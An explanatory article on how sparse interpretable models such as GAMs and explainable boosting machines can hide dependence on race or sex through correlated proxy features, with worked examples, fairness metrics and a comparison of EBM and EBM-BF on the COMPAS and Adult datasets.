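# Feature density and bias masking in interpretable models: how models that use few features can hide unfair dependence on sensitive attributes

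## Additive models, sensitive attributes and what an auditor can see

Bias masking occurs when a model shows little or no effect of a sensitive attribute while other features in the model carry that effect. A feature is any input to the model, such as age, income or zip code. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or nationality, for which unequal treatment is a moral or legal concern. Bias masking matters most for interpretable models, whose workings a person can read directly, because people trust these models based on what they read.

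Courts, lenders, hospitals and welfare offices use such models to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, default, fall ill or claim a benefit wrongly. An auditor who checks only the model's curve for race can miss a racial pattern in these estimates. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes how a fitting procedure that prefers few features can capture that pattern through zip code, which correlates with race, and leave the curve for race flat, as if race made no difference. According to the paper, the danger grows as feature density falls, that is, as fewer features account for most of the model's predictive power.

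### Reading one prediction

Most of the models at issue are generalized additive models (GAMs) or simpler relatives of them. A GAM computes its prediction as a sum of one function per feature:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $E[y]$ is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability $p$ of a yes. The $x_j$ are one person's feature values, and $\beta_0$ is a constant called the intercept. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve that shows how much each value of one feature adds to or subtracts from the sum. The link function $g$ relates the sum to $E[y]$. For yes-or-no outcomes, $g$ is usually the logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, so the contributions add up in log-odds and a last step converts the total into a probability.

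Take an invented model of loan default with an intercept of −2.0 and three shape functions:

| Feature | Value | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | none | −0.5 |
| | one | +0.2 |
| | two or more | +0.9 |
| Monthly income | below $2,500 | +0.5 |
| | $2,500 to $5,000 | +0.1 |
| | above $5,000 | −0.6 |
| Time at current address | under two years | +0.4 |
| | two years or more | −0.3 |

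An applicant with two late payments, an income of $3,000 and eight months at her address gets a total of −2.0 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.4 = −0.6. Her probability of default is $1/(1+e^{0.6})$, or about 35%. If she had lived there for five years, the total would be −1.3 and the probability 21%. This difference in time at an address lowers the log-odds by 0.7 for every applicant, but its effect on the probability varies. For someone with no late payments and an income above $5,000, it lowers the probability from about 6% to 3%.

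Real shape functions have many more steps than these, but the arithmetic is the same. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees. At prediction time, each of its shape functions works as a lookup table, according to *Explainable Boosting Machine*, InterpretML's documentation of the main software package for EBMs. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes scoring systems as linear models, and linear models as GAMs in which every curve is a straight line. A regression coefficient or a points table is therefore a simple shape function, and its reader can miss an effect in the same way.

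The equation rules out interactions, so late payments, for example, cannot count for more among people with low incomes. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) relaxed this restriction by adding terms for selected pairs of features, each of which a reader can still view as a heat map. Current EBM software can find and add such pairs automatically.

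### Why people choose these models for high-stakes decisions

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s, and for a long time people fitted them with splines, which are smooth curves. The tree-based kind goes back to *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012). The paper's preferred procedure starts with every curve at zero and cycles through the features. For each feature, it fits trees of two to four leaves to the current model's remaining error, using only that feature, and adds the result to the feature's curve. Across regression and classification tasks, with the spline GAM's average error set to 1.00, linear models scored 1.45, the best tree-based GAM 0.95, and random forests, which combine features freely, 0.84. The tree-based GAM was therefore less accurate than random forests but much more accurate than linear models.

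In return, the user gets curves to inspect. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, argue that medicine needs models that people can understand, validate, edit and trust, and that this need sometimes limits how accurate a model hospitals can use. Chang and colleagues trained several GAMs to predict death in intensive care, and the EBM's curve for one measure of oxygen uptake dropped sharply at exactly 332. The drop came from the data preparation rather than physiology. Doctors usually skip the test for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332, so many low-risk patients were recorded at that value. A reader of the curve can notice this and correct the data. The spline model was too smooth to represent the drop, and it underestimated risk for other patients with values near 332.

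The accuracy lost by choosing an additive model depends on how much computing time goes into the alternatives. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven GAMs with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. With default settings, the EBM scored 1202, about the same as LightGBM (1206) and slightly below XGBoost (1229), two standard packages for boosted trees. Linear models scored 856. After each method was tuned and several tuned versions of it were combined, the EBM reached 1292 and LightGBM 1532, which means LightGBM should win about four comparisons in five. The finding of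 no strict trade-off is therefore fair for default settings but too generous to GAMs when a team is willing to use the computing time to tune and combine models.

Results from 2026 are consistent with this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but in yes-or-no classification, such as predicting default or reoffending, they had only a slight edge and the methods had no stable ranking. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) introduced a spline model with feature pairs that ranked in the top third of about thirty methods on a 300-dataset benchmark. On 40 regression datasets, it also lost less accuracy than LightGBM when the test cases came from regions missing from the training data. Meanwhile, the most advanced work has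 moved to models pretrained on many tables, which may now beat boosted trees, according to Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*.

An auditor who can see a model's curves may still be unable to interpret them. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the pairwise shape functions of EBMs are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that many GAMs with similar accuracy look different from one another. The curves an auditor sees depend on the fitting method, including how sparse a model it produces.

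### Two meanings of "sparse"

A model can be sparse in the sense that it uses few features. The lasso, a regression method that penalizes the absolute size of coefficients, produces this kind of sparsity by setting some coefficients to exactly zero. EBM-BF ("best first"), a variant of the EBM that Chang and colleagues built for comparison, produces it by always adding the next tree on the single most useful feature. A weaker feature that correlates with a strong one may therefore get little weight or none.

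People also call a model sparse when its curves are flat with few jumps. The fused lasso additive model (FLAM) assigns a weight to every distinct value of a feature and penalizes differences between neighbouring weights, which produces long flat stretches with occasional steps. Such a model can still use every feature, and a model with only two features can have very jagged curves. If the penalty removes every step in a feature's curve, the model no longer uses that feature. From here on, "sparse" means using few features, because only the number of features in use matters for bias masking as discussed here.

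Software defaults also affect how many features an EBM uses. The EBM that Chang and colleagues tested cycles through all features in turn, so it has to consider each one. InterpretML's overview still describes this version, but a post on GitHub describes current default EBMs as "no longer a purely cyclic algorithm". InterpretML now sets the ratio of greedy to cyclic steps to 10 by default, and users have to set it to zero to restore the old behaviour. A default EBM fitted today therefore lies somewhere between the EBM and the EBM-BF of the 2020 comparison, and findings about the cyclic version may not apply to it.

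### Proxies and indirect dependence

A proxy is a feature that is correlated with a sensitive attribute and so carries information about it. The invented loan model has no entry for ethnicity, but suppose that 60% of applicants in group A have moved within the past two years, against 20% in group B. The address curve then contributes an average of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.12 for group A and 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.16 for group B. Address alone makes group A's average log-odds 0.28 higher than group B's. An auditor with only the table of contributions could not detect this gap, because the table does not show what share of each group has moved recently.

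A model depends directly on a sensitive attribute when the attribute is an input and changing only that input changes the prediction. It depends indirectly when other inputs act as proxies for the attribute and produce a group gap, which is a difference in average prediction between the groups. Removing the attribute ends direct dependence, but indirect dependence can stay the same or increase.

Indirect dependence does not prove unfairness. Recent movers may default more often in both groups, in which case the curve reflects a real risk that is more common in group A. Or moving may not predict default within either group, and the curve may only be a proxy for group membership. Both cases can produce the same curve, so an auditor needs data on the groups as well as the model.

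In US discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, whether openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means that a rule that appears neutral burdens one group much more than others without adequate justification.

### Measuring differences between groups

Suppose a lender approves loans for all 2,000 applicants but flags some for extra checks. Its model predicts a default risk of either 60% or 20% for each applicant, and the lender flags those at 60%.

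| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 60%), defaulted | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged (score 60%), repaid | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged (score 20%), defaulted | 100 | 160 |
| Not flagged (score 20%), repaid | 400 | 640 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the decision, here the flag. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The false positive rate is the share flagged among those who repaid, which is 200 of 600 in group A (33%) and 80 of 720 in group B (11%). The false discovery rate is the share who repaid among those flagged, which is 200 of 500 in group A and 80 of 200 in group B, or 40% in both. Calibration means that among people with the same score, the share who have the outcome matches the score. This model is calibrated in both groups, since 60% of the flagged and 20% of the others defaulted in each.

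A lender could defend the model by its calibration, and a reliable customer in group A could object that people like her face three times the risk of being flagged needlessly. Both calculations would be correct. The groups default at different rates, 40% and 28%, and a calibrated score ordinarily produces unequal error rates when default rates differ. A report that a model "is fair" or "is biased" means little unless the reader knows which of these measures it is based on.

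### Three questions to keep apart

To tell whether the model depends on group membership, directly or through proxies, an auditor needs predictions for people whose group is known, as in the address example.

A reader can see a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute only if it shows in the curves or coefficients, and whether it shows can change while the predictions barely do. For example, two models may have the same gap between groups, but one has a visible step in its curve for race, while the other has a flat curve for race and a slightly steeper one for zip code.

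A model can have no gap between groups in its predictions and still make larger errors for small groups. Chang and colleagues give the example of a rare disease. A sparse model can ignore the feature that records the disease and remain accurate overall, even though it predicts worse for the few people who have it. Average error easily hides such failures. If a group makes up 30 of 6,000 people and starts with average error, doubling the error for everyone in it raises the overall error by half a percent.

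## A constructed example: where a group's effect goes when its feature is dropped

In the loan model, the address curve produced a group gap that an auditor could not detect from the model alone. An invented example with known true effects makes it possible to calculate how much of a group's effect ends up in such a proxy. Suppose a person's risk score follows

$$y = 20 + a\,s + b\,z + \text{noise}$$

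where $s$ is a marker equal to 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and $z$ is a postcode index. The noise is unrelated to both. Let $a = 10$ and $b = 5$, with half the population in each group. The index has variance 1 and averages −0.5 in group 0 and +0.5 in group 1, so the group means differ by $D = 1$.

Average risk is then 17.5 in group 0 and 32.5 in group 1. The gap of 15 is $a + bD$, where $a = 10$ comes from group membership itself and $bD = 5$ arises because group 1 lives in postcodes with a higher index. A least-squares regression on both features recovers these effects, so a reader can see the coefficient of 10 on the group marker.

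Without $s$, the regression gives $z$ a different slope:

$$b + a\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = 5 + 10 \times 0.25 = 7.5$$

The covariance is 0.25 because, for two equal groups, it is $D/4$. In effect, the regression replaces the missing marker with its best straight-line guess from the postcode, $0.5 + 0.25z$, and multiplies that guess by 10. The guess averages 0.625 in group 1 and 0.375 in group 0. The difference between these averages always equals $R^2$, the share of variation in $s$ that $z$ explains, which here is 0.25. The group gap in the new model is therefore

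$$bD + aR^2 = 5 + 2.5 = 7.5$$

Half the original gap remains in a model that has no entry for group. Of the ten points that belonged to the marker, 2.5 now reach the gap through the postcode and 7.5 have disappeared from it. The change affects individuals very differently:

| Person | True expected risk | Prediction without $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, $z = -0.5$ | 17.5 | 21.25 |
| Group 0, $z = 1$ | 25 | 32.5 |
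| Group 1, $z = -0.5$ | 27.5 | 21.25 |
| Group 1, $z = 1$ | 35 | 32.5 |

The person in the second row does worst. The model overstates her risk by 7.5 points because her address resembles those of group 1. Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends on where the ten points came from. If they came from prejudiced records, dropping $s$ removed three quarters of the injustice and left the rest in the postcode slope. If they reflect real risk, the model now underestimates group 1 by 3.75 points on average.

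An auditor with group data can detect this hidden dependence. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a test that fits the model with and without the protected attribute and compares the proxy's coefficients. Here, adding $s$ back lowers the postcode slope from 7.5 to 5, so a third of the original slope reflected group membership. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) gives an algorithm for detecting proxies in a linear model that allows for one variable whose use is justified.

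A more familiar test, regressing the model's predictions on group and postcode together, fails because the predictions depend on postcode alone, so the coefficient on group is exactly zero. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that controlling for a proxy in this way typically makes discrimination look smaller than it is. The paper also uses zip codes to show that leaving the proxy out doesn't solve the problem, because an address can carry legitimate information. The postcode does carry such information in the constructed example, where five of the 7.5 points are its own effect.

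### Adding features while withholding the group

The formula extends to any number of features. The term $bD$ becomes the sum of each retained feature's own effect times its difference in group means, and $R^2$ becomes the share of variation in $s$ that the retained features jointly explain. Adding a feature never lowers that share.

Suppose the model gains further features that have no effect on risk. Like the postcode index, each has variance 1 and group means that differ by 1, and within each group the features are unrelated to one another. With $k$ features including the postcode, $R^2 = k/(k+3)$:

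| Features in the model | $R^2$ | Slope on postcode | Slope on each other feature | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 7.50 | none | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.83 | 12.5 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 5.33 | 0.33 | 14.0 |

With 27 features, the gap is almost back to 15, but no single coefficient looks suspicious. The postcode slope is close to its true value of 5, and a reader might dismiss the other 26 slopes as noise.

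Real data can come close to the last row. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) cites research by Bertrand and Kamenica in which people's consumption patterns identified their gender almost perfectly. Withholding the protected attribute, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, has little effect when other features identify it this well. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) describes this policy as generally insufficient to prevent discrimination.

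The effect of feature density therefore depends on whether the model had access to the group marker. In a dense model that includes $s$, the effect of $s$ is visible in its coefficient. A sparse model that dropped $s$ has a smaller gap, part of which now comes from the postcode slope. A dense model that never had $s$ can reproduce nearly the whole gap through many small coefficients. The warning that sparse models mask bias applies when the sensitive attribute was among the candidate features. If the law or the developer has already excluded it, a model with fewer features usually has less information from which to reconstruct it.

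### Why fitting procedures drop the marker

Selection procedures usually compare features after rescaling each to a standard deviation of 1. The marker has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its effect of 10 becomes 5, the same as the postcode's. Lowering the marker's effect $a$ from 10 to 6 breaks the tie, making the rescaled effects 3 for the marker and 5 for the postcode. The correlation between the two features is $r = 0.5$.

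*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes forward selection, the simplest greedy method. The algorithm picks the feature most correlated with the residual, the part of the outcome that the model has not yet explained. It fits that feature, then repeats the search among the others. At the start, each feature's signal (its covariance with the outcome) includes part of the other's effect. The postcode's signal is 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, and the marker's is 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. The postcode therefore enters first, and its slope absorbs some of the group effect. The marker's signal then falls from 5.5 to 3 × (1 − 0.25) = 2.25.

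In general, the marker's remaining signal is its own effect times $1 - R^2$. If the features already chosen explained 90% of the variation in group membership, only 0.3 would remain, and almost any stopping rule would leave the marker out. *Least Angle Regression* (2004) calls forward selection "overly greedy" because it may eliminate useful predictors that are correlated with the first one chosen. Some signal survives unless $R^2$ is exactly 1, and whether it is enough depends on the stopping rule. *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* therefore overstates the problem when it says that after one variable enters, any highly correlated predictor "will never be included".

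The lasso works differently. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, showed that with two standardized features and positive effects, the lasso lowers both coefficients by the same amount until the smaller one reaches zero, even if the features are correlated. If the lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, that amount is $\lambda/(1+r)$. It therefore drops the marker once

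$$\lambda \ge 3(1+r) = 4.5$$

At that point the postcode still has a coefficient of 2.

A higher correlation raises this threshold, so in this setting it delays the marker's removal. The penalty shrinks the postcode's coefficient, which leaves some of the postcode's own signal unexplained, and the marker stays in the model partly because it picks up that signal. The marker is removed because its rescaled effect is smaller. The correlation determines how much of the group effect the postcode carries afterwards.

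This rescaling particularly disadvantages small groups. A 0/1 marker for a group that makes up 5% of the population has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so an effect of ten points counts as only about 2.2. A lasso can drop the marker while keeping a feature that has a much smaller effect on any one person but varies more across the population.

Cycling through all the features changes the order in which they gain weight. If both procedures build up coefficients in very small steps, the best-first procedure raises the postcode's coefficient to 2 before the marker gains any weight, because the postcode has the stronger signal until then. When the cyclic procedure brings the postcode to 2, the marker is already at about 1.6. With enough steps, both procedures reach the true values of 5 and 3, but the difference matters because people stop training early to avoid fitting noise. Chang and colleagues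 compared the two approaches on real data with the EBM and EBM-BF.

Sparse fitting can also keep the marker and drop the postcode. If $a$ were 12, the marker's rescaled effect would be 6, and a greedy model limited to one feature would choose it. Its coefficient would be 12 + 5 = 17, which is the whole group gap. That model overstates the direct effect of group membership but does not mask any of the gap. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) includes a real model of this kind. Its points table for credit card default has only six features, and one of them adds two points for being female.

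### When simplifying makes group membership useful

So far the model has omitted the group marker and kept an ordinary feature, the postcode. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) studies what happens when a model omits ordinary features instead. If $a = 0$ in the constructed example, group membership has no effect on risk. Yet a model that drops the postcode and predicts risk from the marker alone gives the marker a coefficient of $bD = 5$, because the marker becomes informative once the postcode is removed.

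Their model concerns a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits the top share $r$. Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features $x$ and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function $f(x)$ gives the applicant's true qualification, and it ignores group: applicants with the same features are equally qualified. The disadvantage condition says that better feature lists are relatively more common in group A. If $\mu(x,A)$ is the share of the population that has features $x$ and belongs to A, then

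$$f(x) > f(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}$$

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open (for example, "strong grades, any essay"), and everyone in a cell receives its average qualification as a score. At least one cell must mix people with different qualifications. Choosing a few variables or using a short decision tree produces cells like these. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, the average qualification of those admitted, and its equity, the share of those admitted who come from group D. They also assume that every combination of feature values occurs in both groups and that no two averages coincide by accident.

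Their illustration is a college that stops reading admissions essays. To put invented numbers on it, take 200 applicants with strong grades, 100 from each group. Applicants with strong essays have a true qualification of 90 and those with weak essays 50. Sixty applicants in group A and thirty in group D have strong essays, because students in D come from schools with fewer resources. Without the essay, all 200 fall into one cell with a score of 68. If the college has 100 places, it could use any of these rules:

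| Rule | Average qualification of those admitted | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and group | 68 | 50% |
| Ignore essays, use group | 74 | 0% |
| Admit D's strong essay writers first, draw the rest at random | 72 | 59% |
| Read every essay, ignore group | 86 | 36% |

By the first theorem, every simple rule is strictly improvable, meaning that some other rule does at least as well on efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. The third rule in the table improves on the first in this way. The thirty strong writers from D are better qualified than their cell's average, so moving them ahead of the others raises both efficiency and equity.

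The general proof applies a similar change to any simple rule. If a cell contains both groups, the proof removes a small portion of its best-qualified D applicants and ranks them higher, or removes some of its least-qualified A applicants and ranks them lower. The harder case is a rule whose mixed-qualification cells each contain only one group. In that case, the disadvantage condition guarantees that some A applicants score higher than D applicants with identical features. The proof then moves a few of those D applicants up or A applicants down, or puts some of each together in a new cell.

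The second theorem concerns simple or otherwise coarse rules that ignore group. If such a rule puts people with different qualifications in the same cell, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. The proof uses the disadvantage condition, which implies that within any set of two or more feature lists, the A applicants have a higher average qualification than the D applicants. Splitting a cell therefore moves its A members up the ranking and its D members down. In the essay example, the college would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group if it had the essays. Without them, splitting by group changes the scores to 74 for A and 62 for D, and the college fills every place from group A.

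Kleinberg and Mullainathan see the same incentive in a field experiment by Agan and Starr. Some places in the United States had barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, to help people with convictions. Racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly after these bans. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see the record.

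A limit on the number of features can even make group membership the best feature to keep. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where an applicant qualifies by having at least two of three attributes. Suppose each A applicant has each attribute with probability 0.9 and each D applicant with probability 0.1. If a decision-maker can check only one attribute and admits everyone who has it, 91% of those admitted are qualified. If the decision-maker instead admits everyone in group A, 97% are qualified.

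### How far the theorems reach

The first theorem guarantees that some better rule exists, not that using more features will help the disadvantaged group. In the table, reading every essay gives the best average qualification, but D's share falls from 50% to 36% because D has fewer strong essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's worked example shows the same effect: at one admission rate, ranking by true qualification gives lower equity than a rule that uses a single variable. The better rule may also treat the groups differently. The college in the table would have to give strong essays from D priority over equally strong essays from A, and a lender that may not consider race could not adopt the equivalent. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that in many settings the groups differ in something decision-makers may lawfully consider, such as geographic disadvantage. The better rule constructed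 in the proof can also involve a lottery, because it may move only some of a set of identical applicants.

The assumption that true qualification does not depend on group is also demanding, and it fails in the constructed example whenever $a$ is not zero. One could still interpret $a$ as the combined effect of unrecorded features, such as schooling or policing, that differ between the groups. The theorems would then apply to a fuller model that includes those features, but nobody has the data to fit it.

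A lower average in group D is not enough to satisfy the disadvantage condition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which A averages 0.182 and D averages 0.174. But among applicants who have the first feature, D averages 0.825 and A averages 0.72, and D's average is also slightly higher among those who lack it. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, where a comparison between two groups reverses within every subgroup. In this example, adding group membership to a rule based on the first feature helps D and raises efficiency. They leave open how far the condition can be weakened.

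The theorems as stated don't cover sparse GAMs. A GAM with two features gives the same score to people who match on both, but it computes that score by adding the values of two curves, and the sum may not equal the average outcome for that combination of features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave linear models as an open problem for this reason. The theorems also don't address whether a reader can see the inequity in a rule. A points table with an entry for sex is inequitable but completely legible. The incentive in the second theorem is more relevant to bias masking, because discarding informative features makes group membership, or a good proxy for it, more useful for fitting the model.

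Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, removes the disadvantage condition from much of the argument. Without it, Agarwal proves that, among rules that ignore group, a more complex rule can improve accuracy, fairness and equity together. Fairness here is a weighted count of errors, in which errors that hurt D or favour A count at least as much as errors that favour D or hurt A. This measure is attractive because a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, though it need not be perfectly equitable. But because the measure is tied so closely to accuracy, it is less surprising that the two improve together. Agarwal still assumes that group has no effect once all the features are known, and does not cover linear classifiers.

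Liang and colleagues model a regulator who controls which inputs an algorithm may use, while someone else builds the most accurate algorithm from those inputs. They treat an algorithm as fairer when the groups' error rates are closer together. If group identity is a permitted input, banning any other input that matters to decisions leaves every regulator worse off, however they weigh fairness against accuracy. If group identity is not permitted, a regulator who cares enough about fairness may do best by banning test scores altogether. This agrees with the essay table, where extra information helped D only under a rule that could take group into account.

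Langlade and colleagues tested the tension on data. They used an exact solver to find the points table that most favoured each group, among tables of a given size whose error was close to the best achievable. On US census data, where the task is to predict high incomes, every sufficiently accurate table with fewer than 20 nonzero coefficients predicted high incomes for men more often than for women. Larger tables could reverse that. But even small tables could favour women on equal opportunity, which compares only people who really had high incomes.

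On the credit card data, Langlade and colleagues allowed a table's error to exceed the best table's by at most a tenth of the gap between the best table's error and the error from always guessing the more common outcome. With 15 coefficients, the difference between men's and women's predicted default rates could range from 21.5 percentage points against women to 12 against men. With nine, it could range only from 12.4 to 0.9 points, both against women, and they conclude that discrimination against women is then "certifiably inevitable". The solver's guarantee applies to each training sample, but these figures are averages over five samples of 500 people. The 0.9-point minimum has a standard deviation of 10.8 points across the samples, so it is weak evidence about credit card customers in general. It is more certain that the range narrows, because a limit on coefficients can only remove possible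 tables.

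## Recidivism and income data: a dense and a sparse version of the same model

The constructed example had a known group effect, so algebra could show how much of it moved into the postcode slope. In real records the group effect is unknown, so Chang and colleagues (KDD 2021) trained many GAMs on the same records and compared their curves for race and sex. Their most useful comparison is between EBM and EBM-BF, which build curves from the same kind of tree and differ only in how they choose the next feature.

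### The records and the models

The recidivism data cover 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Researchers call the dataset COMPAS, after a commercial risk score whose fairness they have disputed for years. Of these defendants, 45.5% reoffended. The models here predict whether a defendant reoffended from six features, including race, sex and length of stay in jail.

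The income data, known as Adult, come from the 1994 US census. They cover 32,561 people and 14 features, including age, occupation, race and sex. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, as about 24% of them did. Men in the data earn more on average than women. Chang and colleagues added eight other datasets, six of them medical, to compare accuracy and feature density more broadly.

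Besides the EBM and EBM-BF, the researchers fitted a spline GAM, FLAM, logistic regression with two simple variants, and two GAMs built with the boosted-tree package XGBoost. Limiting each XGBoost tree to a single split produces a GAM because no tree can then combine features. The plain version, XGB, uses the best feature for each tree. XGB-L2 assigns each tree one feature at random, so weak features are also used. For every dataset, they used 70% of the records for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

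The EBM adds trees to each feature in turn, whereas EBM-BF adds each tree to the most useful feature. Chang and colleagues trained both with the same learning rate, averaging over resampled data and stopping rule, which ends training when 50 more trees bring no improvement on the validation data. A consistent difference between the two race curves therefore comes from how the procedures choose features.

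### Measuring feature density

To check that EBM-BF really is sparser, Chang and colleagues devised the feature density measure. They compute it on a finished model, without refitting anything:

1. Remove every curve, keep the intercept and measure the error on the test data. Call this error 100.
2. Put back the curve that lowers the validation error most, and measure the test error again.
3. Repeat until all the curves are back. Call the final error 0 and rescale the errors in between.
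4. Plot the remaining error against the number of curves restored, and take the area under the line, divided by the number of features.

Suppose that a model has four features and that its remaining error falls from 100 to 40, 15, 5 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule) gives a density of

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{100+40}{2}+\frac{40+15}{2}+\frac{15+5}{2}+\frac{5+0}{2}\right)=27.5$$

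The density would be 50 if all four features contributed equally and 12.5 if only one contributed.

The paper defines the measure as a "normalized area under this curve" but gives no rule for calculating the area. It gives the expected value as close to 50 for a dense model and close to 0 for an extremely sparse one. The trapezoid rule gives exactly 50 for an even spread. Averaging the four errors that remain after each step would give exactly 0 for the one-feature model, but only 37.5 for the even spread. The two rules nearly agree when there are many features.

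Under the trapezoid rule, a model that relies on a single feature gets the lowest possible density score, which is 50 divided by the number of features in the dataset. This minimum is 8.3 for COMPAS (six features), 3.6 for Adult (14) and 0.9 for the widest dataset in the study (57). Density scores can therefore be used to compare models on the same data, but a score of 17 on COMPAS isn't equivalent to a score of 17 on Adult.

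Density also changes little when a weak feature stops contributing to the model. Suppose that the third feature in the example now also removes the error that the fourth used to remove, so that the remaining error runs 100, 40, 15, 0, 0. The fourth feature's curve is now flat, yet density has fallen only from 27.5 to 26.25. If the fourth feature were race, an auditor who saw a racial effect before the change would now see none.

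The results below use AUC as the measure of accuracy. For COMPAS, AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not reoffend. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Model | Density, COMPAS | Density, Adult | Average density, ten datasets | AUC, COMPAS (%) | AUC, Adult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGB-L2 | 18.3 | 33.9 | 21.7 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
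| EBM | 18.3 | 27.1 | 20.4 | 74.3 | 93.0 |
| Logistic regression | 17.7 | 22.0 | 19.4 | 72.7 | 90.9 |
| Spline | 17.3 | 20.5 | 19.3 | 74.3 | 92.0 |
| XGB | 17.9 | 29.0 | 18.8 | 74.5 | 92.8 |
| Lasso | 17.7 | 21.3 | 17.9 | not given | not given |
| FLAM | 17.2 | 21.1 | 17.2 | 74.2 | 92.5 |
| EBM-BF | 17.0 | 22.6 | 16.2 | 74.5 | 92.8 |

The EBM has a higher density than EBM-BF on all ten datasets, so the change to the fitting procedure has the intended effect.

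### The curves for race and sex

On COMPAS, the EBM's curves show clear differences between racial groups and between the sexes, while EBM-BF's curves show a tiny effect or none. In log-odds, the vertical axis runs from about −0.6 to 0.1 on the race plot and from about −0.3 to 0.05 on the sex plot. Since EBM-BF is nearly flat, the EBM's largest differences are probably close to the widths of those ranges. A difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of reoffending by 1.8, and one of 0.3 multiplies them by 1.35. On Adult, the axes are wider, from about −0.8 to 0.2 for race and −0.6 to 0.2 for sex, and EBM-BF again shows little effect.

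Accuracy does not reveal this. On COMPAS, the EBM's AUC is 74.3 and EBM-BF's is 74.5, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.7 across runs. Choosing by accuracy alone would, if anything, favor EBM-BF, the model with the flat curve for race.

The two models differ in just one step, so this pair is enough to show that a flat race curve can be a product of the fitting procedure. Chang and colleagues also conclude that "stronger, correlated features" in EBM-BF carry the bias, but their evidence for this is indirect because they don't report either model's average prediction by race. The racial effect may have moved into the other curves, or part of it may have disappeared from the predictions, as 7.5 of the marker's ten points did in the constructed example. Comparing the two models' group gaps would show how much moved. The paper's introduction describes a zip code that carries racial bias, but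 that case is hypothetical. The COMPAS data has only five features other than race that could carry a racial pattern, and one of them is sex.

The EBM's curve doesn't measure racial bias either. The paper concedes that there is no easy way to judge which model is more "causally" correct. A cyclic EBM gives every feature a curve, relevant or not, so an auditor has to check whether the differences in the race curve are larger than chance would produce. The InterpretML software helps by fitting the model on repeated resamples of the data and using them to draw error bounds around each curve. Correlation between features is a harder problem. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reviews several ways in which these models can be nonidentifiable, meaning that the data don't determine a unique set of curves. It urges restraint in calling additive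 models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

### Density alone does not predict masking

Low density alone is not enough to flatten the race curve. On COMPAS, FLAM and the spline model both show a racial effect, although their densities (17.2 and 17.3) are close to that of EBM-BF (17.0).

All eight densities on COMPAS lie between 17.0 and 18.3, and under the trapezoid rule 8.3 points of each are the minimum possible. The densities imply that the errors remaining after each of the first five features add up to about 52 for EBM-BF, 53 for FLAM and 60 for the EBM. The one-unit difference between EBM-BF and FLAM, on a scale where the starting error alone is 100, cannot account for the presence or absence of a racial effect.

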